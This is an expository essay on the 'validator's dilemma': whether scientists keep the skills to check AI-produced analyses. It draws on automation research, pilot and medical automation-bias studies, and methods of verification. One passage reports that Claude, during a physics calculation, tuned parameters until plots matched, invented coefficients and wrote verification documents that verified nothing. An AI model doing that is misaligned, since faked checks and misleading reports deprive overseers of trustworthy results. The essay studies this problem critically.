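# The validator's dilemma: checking AI results in science while losing the skills to check them

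## The argument and its background

The validator's dilemma is a problem about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in scientific research. AI systems now produce large numbers of analyses, proofs and hypotheses, and scientists have to validate them by deciding whether each result is correct and supports the claims that rest on it. The worry is that people learn to validate such results by producing them themselves, and that AI is taking over that work. The name is descriptive and has no established author. The problem differs from the "verifier's dilemma" of blockchain research, which concerns whether participants in a shared ledger gain anything by checking one another's transactions.

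Suppose a doctoral student in astrophysics, early in her second year, asks an AI agent (a language model that plans a task and carries it out with software tools) to measure how strongly the galaxies in a public catalogue cluster. The next morning she has working code, a fitted curve, six plots and four pages of text. The curve has roughly the shape she expected from published papers. Her supervisor wants to know by Thursday whether the group can build on the measurement. She can mostly follow the code, and nothing in the plots looks odd to her, but she has never written an analysis like this and does not know where such analyses usually go wrong.

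The student is hypothetical, but agents that do this work exist. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes coding agents that take a research idea and a dataset, write and run the analysis, interpret the output and repeat the cycle on their own. A real case from physics went well because the person supervising the agent was a professor. Sokol (2026) reports in *The Last Astronomers* that Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude through a theoretical calculation and had a publishable paper in two weeks instead of the year he would have expected. The first draft looked professional but was wrong. According to *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, an essay by the Berkeley cosmologist Minas Karamanis (2026), Claude had adjusted parameters until the plots matched, invented coefficients and written verification documents that verified nothing. One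 logarithmic term looked suspicious to Schwartz because he had computed similar terms by hand for years, which the hypothetical student has not done.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Told as a story, the argument runs together several claims that can be true or false separately. There are four of them:

- The need premise: machine results contain errors that matter, and people must be able to catch them.
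- The skill premise: catching those errors takes expertise in the kind of work that produced the result.
- The practice premise: people acquire and keep that expertise by doing the work themselves.
- The displacement premise: the use of AI removes the work through which scientists would acquire or keep the expertise.

If all four hold, then the more research AI does, the less able scientists become to catch the errors in it.

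The conclusion follows only if all the premises hold. If AI systems stopped making errors that matter, or other software reliably caught them, astronomers could forget how to fit a clustering signal without making any result worse, much as most people have forgotten how to extract a square root on paper. The conclusion also would not follow if people could check a result without knowing how to produce one. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that two numbers are the factors of a third, even if finding those factors took months of computing. If most of science worked like that, the student could run some equivalent test before Thursday. The practice premise would fail if textbooks, or drills in spotting planted errors, made people as good at noticing problems as Schwartz is, because universities could then train checkers directly. The displacement premise would fail if AI mostly did work that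 nobody would otherwise have done, while students went on doing as much by hand as before.

So the argument is more fragile than it sounds. If each of the four premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent. The premises also hold to different degrees in different fields. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, points out that researchers can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein's function, they have to make the protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system.

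The argument also depends on timing. The senior scientists who supervise AI today trained before it could do their work. Their expertise will leave science slowly, as they retire, and by then AI may make far fewer errors. Karamanis, who has been hearing "just wait" since 2023, replies that better models only widen the range of problems a supervised agent can tackle, and that the supervisor must still know what the answer should look like. He may be right, but this restates the need premise without giving evidence for it. Schwartz's experiment shows that a model from early 2026 needed expert supervision, which doesn't establish that a model from 2031 will need it too.

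### Losing a skill and never having it

Deskilling is the decline of a skill through lack of use. An astronomer who wrote her own analysis code for ten years and has left it to an AI agent for the last three may be deskilling. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during a scientist's training. People often use "deskilling" for both. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on AI agents in science, warns that agents could "de-skill" new generations of scientists before they develop the judgement to use the tools well, which is never-skilling under these definitions.

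The difference matters because someone who has lost a skill may regain it with practice, and at least knows what she could once do. Someone who never had it has nothing to recover, and neither she nor anyone else may notice the gap. Karamanis illustrates this with two imaginary doctoral students, Alice and Bob, who each get a year-long project in astrophysics. Alice does hers by hand, with the usual sign errors and dead ends. Bob has an agent summarise his reading, debug his code and write his paper. Their weekly meetings sound alike and each publishes one solid paper, so they look equal on any measure a hiring committee uses. Without the agent, though, Bob still has only the skills of a first-year student. Karamanis does not object to the tools themselves. He and most people in his group use them, and he thinks his colleagues do so safely because they learned the work first.

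Alice and Bob are a thought experiment, and Karamanis stipulates Bob's ignorance. A real Bob might learn a good deal from watching an agent fix his code. But trainees do seem to have the most exposure. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more than twice as often as women in social science research* reports that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers use coding agents far more than professors do, overwhelmingly to write code for data analysis. If AI does erode expertise, never-skilling is probably the larger part of the problem.

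### Wrong results and results that nobody understands

A second distinction is between results that are false and results that are correct but that no human understands. The student's number might be false, and the group might build three more papers on it. Or it might be correct, though nobody in the group could explain why. The validator's dilemma, strictly speaking, is about false results, but many people who worry about AI in science care at least as much about the second kind.

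In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example: an AI system discovers a cure for cancer that passes its animal and human trials, but no one can explain it. The cure has been validated, and doctors already face a milder version of this situation when they prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. For Trotta (2026), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, something has still gone wrong, because the primary aim of academia is to advance knowledge *for humans*. David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, says people in his field want to do astrophysics more than they want to learn the answers. His colleague Cecilia Garraffo at Harvard disagrees sharply. She told Sokol that if a tool reaches the truth faster, holding it back so that people can feel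 they made the discovery is "very narcissistic, in a way."

That disagreement is about what science is for, so better AI will not settle it. A flawless AI would remove the validator's dilemma but not Trotta's objection. The two problems are still connected in practice, because someone who understands why a result should hold is better able to notice when it does not.

### What AI does in research in late 2026

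The displacement premise depends on which tasks scientists hand over, and data analysis, the kind of work Alice spent her year on, is high on the list. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7 percent of sessions with the ordinary Claude products and 48.1 percent of those with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). By Anthropic's figures, researchers spend 27.6 percent of their own time on data analysis, so it takes up a larger share of their Claude sessions than of their working time.

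Scientists use ChatGPT for a different mix of work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. It also measured how often scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output. On average, they did so after about a third of requests, and more often, within the same kind of task, when a request called for more scientific expertise. Scientists may also have checked the other answers by reading them closely or testing them in the laboratory, without typing anything further. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if scientists know that answers to difficult requests are more likely to contain errors.

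Agents also propose hypotheses. Google DeepMind reports that Gary Peltz at Stanford picked two existing drugs to test against liver fibrosis, while its Co-Scientist agent picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's did. Only the laboratory tests showed which drugs worked, and an agent can list candidates much faster than anyone can run such tests.

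The best data on how this affects the rest of the research process come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed use AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving estimated it at just under seven hours a week on average (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026), and they put most of that time back into research.

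Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and that 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. About 44 percent of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

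These figures are self-reported estimates from scientists on online panels, which may over-represent keen users of AI. More importantly for this argument, "validation" covers two different shortages. A backlog of hypotheses waiting for laboratory tests is a shortage of benches, reagents and time, which more money for laboratories would ease. The validator's dilemma is about a shortage of people who can tell that an analysis is wrong. The hours scientists spend checking output are relevant to that second shortage, and they show that people still do a lot of checking. The survey figures don't measure how many errors the checkers catch or miss.

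### Who has made the argument

By 2026 versions of the argument were coming from several sources, including companies that sell AI systems. Google DeepMind concedes that missing an agent's errors wastes time and resources, and that catching them can require a scientist with deep expertise. Together with its warning about new scientists, this makes up most of the dilemma. Noble (2026), a biomedical engineer at Oxford who has worked on medical images for nearly thirty years, argues in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* that scientists must be able to challenge the output of AI models. She holds that the models' opacity makes a wrong answer easier to accept, particularly when it agrees with the researcher's own hypothesis, and she fears that scientists may lose "the habit of thinking." Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* states the displacement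 premise most bluntly. In it, an academic warns that researchers who use AI as cheap "proxy graduate students" for routine tasks may be putting training in their field at risk.

Salatino and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. They see the researcher changing from a creator into a curator who remains responsible for work a machine has done. As agents take over the early stages of research, they also remove the difficulties that build expertise, so the next generation may be unable to identify technical errors or spot a model's fabrications. Peer review then suffers too, because reviewers who lack these skills have to rely on AI reviews. Salatino and colleagues say they deliberately exaggerated the risks to mark an upper bound, a caveat that is easily lost when others repeat the argument.

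None of these writers measured skill. The fullest study of people who supervise AI every day comes from software. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, recruiting about half through posts on internal message channels and half through direct messages to members of 20 teams. It interviewed the first 53 who responded, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code use from February and August of that year. Staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, so a person still supervised most of what Claude did.

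The study calls this difficulty the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervision, and supervision requires "the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse." One engineer worried less about being unable to write code than about losing "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about." A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort a talented junior might propose and only an experienced person would recognize as dangerous. Others described losing practice. When they debugged a hard problem by hand, they read a lot of code and documentation that turned out to be irrelevant but helped them understand the whole system, whereas Claude goes straight to the fault. The transcripts fit this account, at least loosely. Between February and August, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human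 input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, while human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

Several engineers did not accept the paradox. One agreed that his skills were fading but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". That is a reasonable answer to deskilling, but it doesn't address never-skilling. A senior colleague recognized the difference. She could judge Claude's output because she had learned the hard way, and earlier in her career she would have needed deliberate effort to keep learning. Another engineer said that trying out ideas faster had sped up his learning. One survey figure also counts against the displacement premise. Staff estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, and such work takes no practice away from anyone.

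This evidence is testimony, since Anthropic did not test whether anyone had become worse at finding errors. People with strong views were more likely to respond. The answers were not anonymous, and employees of an AI company have some reason to praise its product, which if anything makes their misgivings more believable. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which have long been surpassed. Checking is also easier for software engineers, who can often run the code to see whether it works, than for the astrophysics student, who has no such direct test for her number. Still, the interviews show that skilled people noticed the dilemma in their own work within months of handing it over, much as Lisanne Bainbridge had described it in 1983 for the operators of automated industrial plants.

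## What automation research found about people who supervise machines

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is a five-page paper about control rooms in the process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used reasoning rather than an experiment to work out what happens to a job when engineers automate the parts they know how to automate. People who study the supervision of machines still start from her argument.

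### The ironies of automation

A designer who thinks of human operators as slow and unreliable will try to remove them from the system. But no designer can automate everything, so the operators keep the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection. They check that the automatic system is working, and when it isn't, they take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few actions, and the output settles quickly, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge held that this ability fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

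Knowledge of the process fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge thought they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing what happens. They won't understand or remember much of what they're taught in a classroom without practical exercises. This is the practice premise applied to control rooms. She also anticipated never-skilling. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Karamanis makes the same point about his colleagues in astrophysics.

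Bainbridge thought that people are bad at monitoring, even though it sounds easier than taking over. She cited experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because they can copy figures without taking them in.

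Bainbridge also identified a problem that better attention would not solve. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks an operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot redo them at the computer's speed and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, but that is true only where checking a decision takes the same abilities as making it.

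Her modest remedies were a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators would have to learn general strategies for dealing with the unfamiliar. They get plenty of such practice in a normal day at a plant with frequent alarms, but almost none at one that hardly ever fails. The last of her ironies is therefore that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training.

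*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extended the argument to systems that learn from data. Mica Endsley studies situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. She argued that people struggle to form an accurate picture of how a learned system works, and that the picture goes out of date when the system changes. The system may also have biases that neither its developers nor its users know about. Fluent answers lack the cues people normally use to decide how far to trust information, such as its source, its age and any conflicting data. Another of her ironies was that AI was still not very intelligent, a point that has dated badly. Her examples came from the first months of ChatGPT.

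Her central generalisation, which she calls the automation conundrum, does not depend on it. She argues that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. If she is right, better models will not remove the problem, because people will get worse at catching the errors that remain.

Fewer errors can get through even when supervisors check less well. Suppose an agent gets 20 in every 100 analyses wrong and its supervisor catches 80 percent of the errors, so four slip past. A better agent gets one in 100 wrong, and its supervisor, now inattentive, catches only 20 percent. On average, 0.8 errors per 100 analyses then slip past, a fifth as many as before. The conundrum is a reason to expect weaker checking, but whether science becomes less reliable also depends on how fast the machine's errors decline and how serious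 the remaining ones are.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the claim that skills fade. They recruited 16 working airline pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Each pilot flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center while the researchers switched off different parts of the automation and graded the flying.

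The pilots' ability to fly by hand had mostly survived. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make. Yet their accuracy on arrival and approach did not differ significantly with the level of automation. They did miss more of their assigned speeds on arrival when flying by hand, 15 to 23 percent against 8 percent, and 16 pilots are too few to rule out a real difference. Still, Bainbridge seems to have been too pessimistic about manual skill, at least in people who once learned it thoroughly.

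Navigation was much worse. All the pilots had trained to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one flew the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they failed at consulting the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next.

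The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings for them. In all but one case the pilot said something was wrong, but fewer could work out what it was. When one heading indicator gave false readings, ten pilots compared it with the working indicators elsewhere in the cockpit, and nine identified the fault. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off.

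A scientist's ability to validate an analysis is much more like navigation and diagnosis than like manual control, so this finding counts against the optimistic view of deskilling. However, Casner and colleagues had to infer the decline, because they did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who fly without automation. They could draw on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' control skills had lasted, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

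Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 6.9 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). If the suggestion is right, attentive supervision is a form of practice, and a scientist who works through an agent's analysis line by line might stay competent without writing any code, contrary to the practice premise. The correlations can't establish that attention preserves skill, because distractible people may simply fly worse. Casner and colleagues also doubted whether people can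 become much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

### Rare errors and wrong advice

Bainbridge's case against human monitors includes two easily confused claims: attention fades during a long watch, and people watch less carefully when faults are rare. Mackworth's experiments support the first claim, but it matters little to a scientist, who can read an analysis for twenty minutes and then take a break. Bainbridge relied on reasoning for the second. She thought operators would not keep looking at a display if the computer behind it hardly ever failed.

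The reasoning plausibly applies to science too. Suppose the astrophysics student checks four of her agent's analyses a week and one in 200 contains a serious error. She will encounter about one a year, so she has little chance to learn what serious errors look like, and checking less becomes easier to justify with every clean result. Bainbridge rejected deliberately making the computer fail more often, because the operators would then stop trusting it.

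Experiments on automation bias provide firmer evidence, and most of the good ones come from medicine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook problems it doesn't flag. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students and asked them to classify each ear as normal, infected or filled with fluid. The participants then saw the same images in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities so that they favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

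Overall accuracy rose from 64 to 75 percent. On the three images with wrong advice, it fell from 35 to 17 percent among the students and from 56 to 36 percent among physicians with at least eleven years of experience. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the less experienced were misled more often. With the wrong advice, the experienced physicians were still right about twice as often as the students, but their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, compared with 18 for the students. Experience helped on these images mainly because the experienced physicians were more accurate to begin with.

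The counts of individual decisions are more worrying, because participants who disagreed with the AI gave way about half the time whether it was right or wrong. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the participant changed to a wrong answer in 174 of 322 cases (54 percent). When the participant was wrong and the AI was right, the participant accepted the correction in 784 of 1,530 cases (51 percent). Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since participants also dropped a right answer 9 percent of the time when the AI agreed with it. Three images are also very few, and participants had found them harder than the others from the start.

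Experience protected radiologists more clearly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposedly new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly. This supports the skill premise, since expertise made people much better at resisting wrong suggestions, although even the very experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

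### How far scientists resemble operators

Scientists have several advantages over pilots and control-room staff, most obviously time. The student has until Thursday, whereas a pilot with a false airspeed reading may have seconds. Bainbridge noted that manual operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the state of the plant, which someone who must take over suddenly cannot do. A scientist can spend a week getting that feel. Bainbridge also concluded that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so the part of her argument about emergencies mostly does not apply to scientists.

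More time may not make automation bias less common, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI predictions. The experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong AI prediction at a rate of about 7 percent. They did so no more often under time pressure, but their errors were larger.

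Scientists can also repeat a check on new data or by another method, but whether they learn from the repetition depends on how they do it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes an experiment in which 118 physicians decided, one patient at a time, whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The drug was useless, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, yet they treated 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

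Because the AI had labeled some patients "highly sensitive", the physicians seldom withheld the drug from them, and so rarely saw them recover without it. A scientist who reruns an agent's analysis with the agent's own assumptions makes the same mistake. But the AI cannot explain the whole error, because the physicians also overrated the drug for patients the AI had marked as poor candidates. The disease was also invented, so the physicians had no background knowledge to check the label against. Scientists working in their own field usually have such knowledge, and many have more practice designing fair comparisons.

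Repeating a check also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Rerunning an astrophysical analysis by hand can take months, much more work than correcting a label.

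Science also has many more checkers than a cockpit. Colleagues, referees and rival groups may catch what the student misses, but they help less if they all depend on the same tools. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of scientific monocultures, in which a few AI-friendly methods crowd out the others and the whole field becomes more vulnerable to the same errors. They have not measured this risk.

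Scientists are worse off than pilots in one respect, because their errors set off no alarm. The pilots who trusted the false airspeed at least got a stall warning. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. Claude did something similar when it adjusted parameters in Schwartz's calculation until the plots matched. A wrong measurement of galaxy clustering causes no crash, and other groups can build on it for years. Corrections can be slow even after experts object. Within months of the 2023 paper on the A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory in California, two chemists disputed its claims, but *Nature* did not correct it until 2026. Late feedback also slows learning, because people cannot learn from an error they missed until they hear about it.

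da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, apply Bainbridge directly to "self-driving" laboratories, where AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Their main concern is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully put into words and mostly learn by practice beside others. An experienced chemist can feel when something is wrong with a pipette and has a sense of when to distrust a reading. Young scientists who grow up with robots may never develop this. Systematic errors then enter the results through overreliance, and deskilling keeps anyone from recognising them until late.

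This opinion article does not measure skill, and its contrast between good and bad human oversight is shaky because one of its two examples of good oversight comes from the A-Lab's own lead authors. Its survey evidence is more interesting, partly because it suggests that researchers do not trust AI blindly. In a Wiley survey, the share of researchers using AI rose from 45 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2025, while the share worried about fabricated output rose from 51 to 64 percent. da Silva and colleagues take this to mean that experience corrects hype. They may be right, but worrying about errors in general does not help a scientist find a specific one.

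### Why a checker may not notice the loss

Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, suggest that a scientist might not know her skills are slipping, and so might not practise more or ask for help. They describe illusions of understanding, in which people believe they understand more than they do, often because they mistake knowledge they can get from others for their own. In experiments they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. People who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew, as did students who had answered test questions with AI help.

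People who supervise machines also have difficulty judging their own awareness. Endsley combined 37 studies of situation awareness and found that people's ratings of their own awareness were only very weakly related to their actual awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46 percent thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported becoming more complacent. Professional experience may not help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which a manipulated asking price swayed estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it.

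So a scientist's assurance that she can still judge an agent's work is weak evidence that she can. Claims by people that AI is ruining their skills are also weak evidence, because these people are no better at judging their own competence.

No one knows how badly this affects trained scientists. The experiments on internet searching and AI-assisted tests did not involve scientists judging work in their own specialities, and Messeri and Crockett list as an open question whether expertise protects against such illusions. They consider the risk low when researchers use AI for work they could do themselves given enough time, such as writing code. They are more concerned about scientists who use it outside their own field, where people tend to trust AI more and are less able to tell when a result is too good to be true. The hypothetical student is in that position within her own field, because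 she has never done this kind of analysis.

The Anthropic engineers who noticed that they were losing practice are a partial exception, but they had their own earlier work to compare with.

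## Ways of checking a machine result and the skills each needs

The student with the galaxy measurement can test it before Thursday by asking whether it is plausible, reading the agent's code, repeating the analysis by another method, auditing the data, or finding out how often the agent has been right before. A chemist or biologist could also run an experiment. The premise that checking a result requires the skills scientists are losing fits some of these checks much better than others.

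### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 and 97 do so takes one multiplication. Cook (2024) gives an extreme version in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Many equations in physics are similar, because substituting a proposed solution shows whether it works.

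For other tasks, the gap between the work of checking and the work of doing is smaller. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but testing whether it benefits people in general would take years.

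How hard a result is to check depends partly on the form of the claim. A factorisation is a claim that certain numbers exist, and the numbers themselves are the proof. If an AI system reports a new compound, the claim is that nobody has ever made it, and no single observation can confirm that. A chemist has to search the literature and can still miss a paper that describes the compound under another name. The same is true of claims that an effect is absent, which no single observation can confirm. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 1,000. A trial of 300 patients has a 74 percent chance of finding no case, and researchers would need about 3,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

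Some negative claims can be checked quickly. Cook's *Automation and Validation* describes certificates, which let someone confirm a calculation with far less effort than it took to carry out. Mathematicians have certificates showing that a large number is prime, meaning it has no factors other than 1 and itself. But these certificates depend on theorems about numbers, and chemists have no theorem that rules out an overlooked paper.

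Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a teacher can mark a competition problem at a glance, and with a good set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it. Writing the key or the tests usually takes expertise, but one expert can do it for thousands of checkers, so a field could in principle need fewer experts than the skill premise suggests.

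### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares a result with what the checker already knows about the world. Suppose an AI system gives the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing back and forth once, as 2π√(g/L), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Length is in metres and g is in metres per second squared, so √(g/L) has units of 1/second. A period must be in seconds, so the formula is wrong, and the checker can see this without knowing any mechanics.

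Now suppose the system gives π√(L/g) for the period of a pendulum. The units are right, but the answer is half what it should be, because the correct formula is 2π√(L/g). A units check can't detect the missing 2, which has no units, but comparing the result with a known value can. With g at about 9.8 metres per second squared, the wrong formula gives 1 second for a pendulum 1 metre long, whereas a real one takes about 2 seconds. Someone who doesn't know that can measure it with a string, a weight and a watch.

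Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, use the same pendulum to show the limits of some checks. The period should not depend on the mass, and a longer pendulum should swing more slowly, but any multiple of √(L/g) meets both expectations. A rough estimate of size can catch larger mistakes. They calculate that sunlight at the Earth's distance delivers about 1,400 watts per square metre, which fits the roughly 1,000 watts that reach the ground at midday. This comparison would reveal a missing factor of 4π, which would give almost 18,000 watts, but would miss an error of 20 percent.

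Hofmann and colleagues argue that checking a formula this way requires an expectation formed independently of the formula. Forming one takes some knowledge of physics. Suppose an AI system derives the acceleration of a block sliding down a slope. Trying an angle of 27 degrees gives a number, but the checker doesn't know in advance what it should be. At 90 degrees, a limiting case, the slope is vertical and the block is in free fall, so the acceleration must be g. The checker has to understand the situation well enough to choose that angle. The 31 physicists Hofmann and colleagues surveyed judged limiting cases harder for students than units.

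Conservation laws provide similar checks. If the total energy of a frictionless pendulum rises during a simulation, the program has a bug. But a simulation with the wrong value of g can still conserve energy. These checks can also miss a false assumption. The pendulum formula holds only for small swings, and a pendulum released at 60 degrees from the vertical takes about 7 percent longer per swing than the formula predicts. Neither the units nor the 2-second test would reveal that an agent had applied the formula to too large a swing.

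Beginners often fail to use checks they know. In one exam study in *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013), no student checked an answer spontaneously. On one question, checking the units could have alerted 33 percent of the 40 students to a mistake. When a second exam asked students to check units, they did so successfully. Software could easily remind students to check units, or check them itself. It is harder for software to supply an expectation about the physics, and the students in the first study struggled to say what their solutions meant.

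### Reading the derivation or code

Someone who reads a derivation line by line can catch errors that don't show in the final answer, such as a step that the system asserted without deriving it. A proof assistant can check the steps of a proof written in a formal language, but any other derivation needs a reader who knows the methods well enough to follow each step.

Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, examined how 20 trainee physics teachers in Uruguay judged AI solutions to a physics problem. The trainees first tried to calculate the electric field of a charged rod themselves, which requires integral calculus. Eight solved it at least partly, and 12 did not reach a consistent answer. Each then asked ChatGPT or Gemini to solve the problem and read the response once. All 20 AI solutions were correct, but no trainee accepted one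 outright. Sixteen thought the AI's solution was probably valid but wanted to check something first, and four withheld acceptance.

The trainees who had solved the problem checked signs, units and the logic of the procedure, often against their own work. Those who had failed could not follow the integration. "Since I do not understand the integration steps, I cannot accept the solution," one wrote. But ten of the 12 who had failed leaned towards accepting the solution, as did six of the eight who had solved the problem. A supervisor who saw only the verdicts could not have told which trainees had really checked. This supports the skill premise, although we can't tell from the study who would have caught an error, because the solution contained none. The trainees had also just written down their criteria for a valid solution, which probably made them more cautious than usual.

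Being able to solve a problem may not be enough to check an AI solution to it, though. *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing introductory physics students at an American university for this task. Fifteen groups solved a textbook problem about a sphere rolling down a ramp, while nine groups critiqued an AI solution to the same problem using 15 guiding questions. All 24 groups then judged an AI solution to a harder problem, in which a small sphere rolls inside a spinning bowl. The AI had skipped the required numerical calculation and given only a rough plot.

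Many groups that had solved the first problem gave the AI solution high marks, largely because it looked polished. Several others objected because of their own misconceptions. The groups that had practised critique found the real gap more often. Borse and colleagues conclude that evaluating AI work takes practice at critique as well as knowledge of physics. If so, universities could teach checking directly, at least in part. But the comparison favoured the critique groups, because the guiding questions used the same categories as the final evaluation. It also involved beginners with half an hour of preparation, so it doesn't show that critique practice can replace years of research.

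### Repeating the work by another method

If two methods with different weaknesses give the same answer, an error in either one becomes less likely. This check can reveal mistakes that nobody found by reading, but it requires a second method and misses errors that both methods share. According to *Teaching vs. learning*, a paper on physics instruction, experts can and generally do check their answers by alternative methods, while novices usually know only one way to solve a problem.

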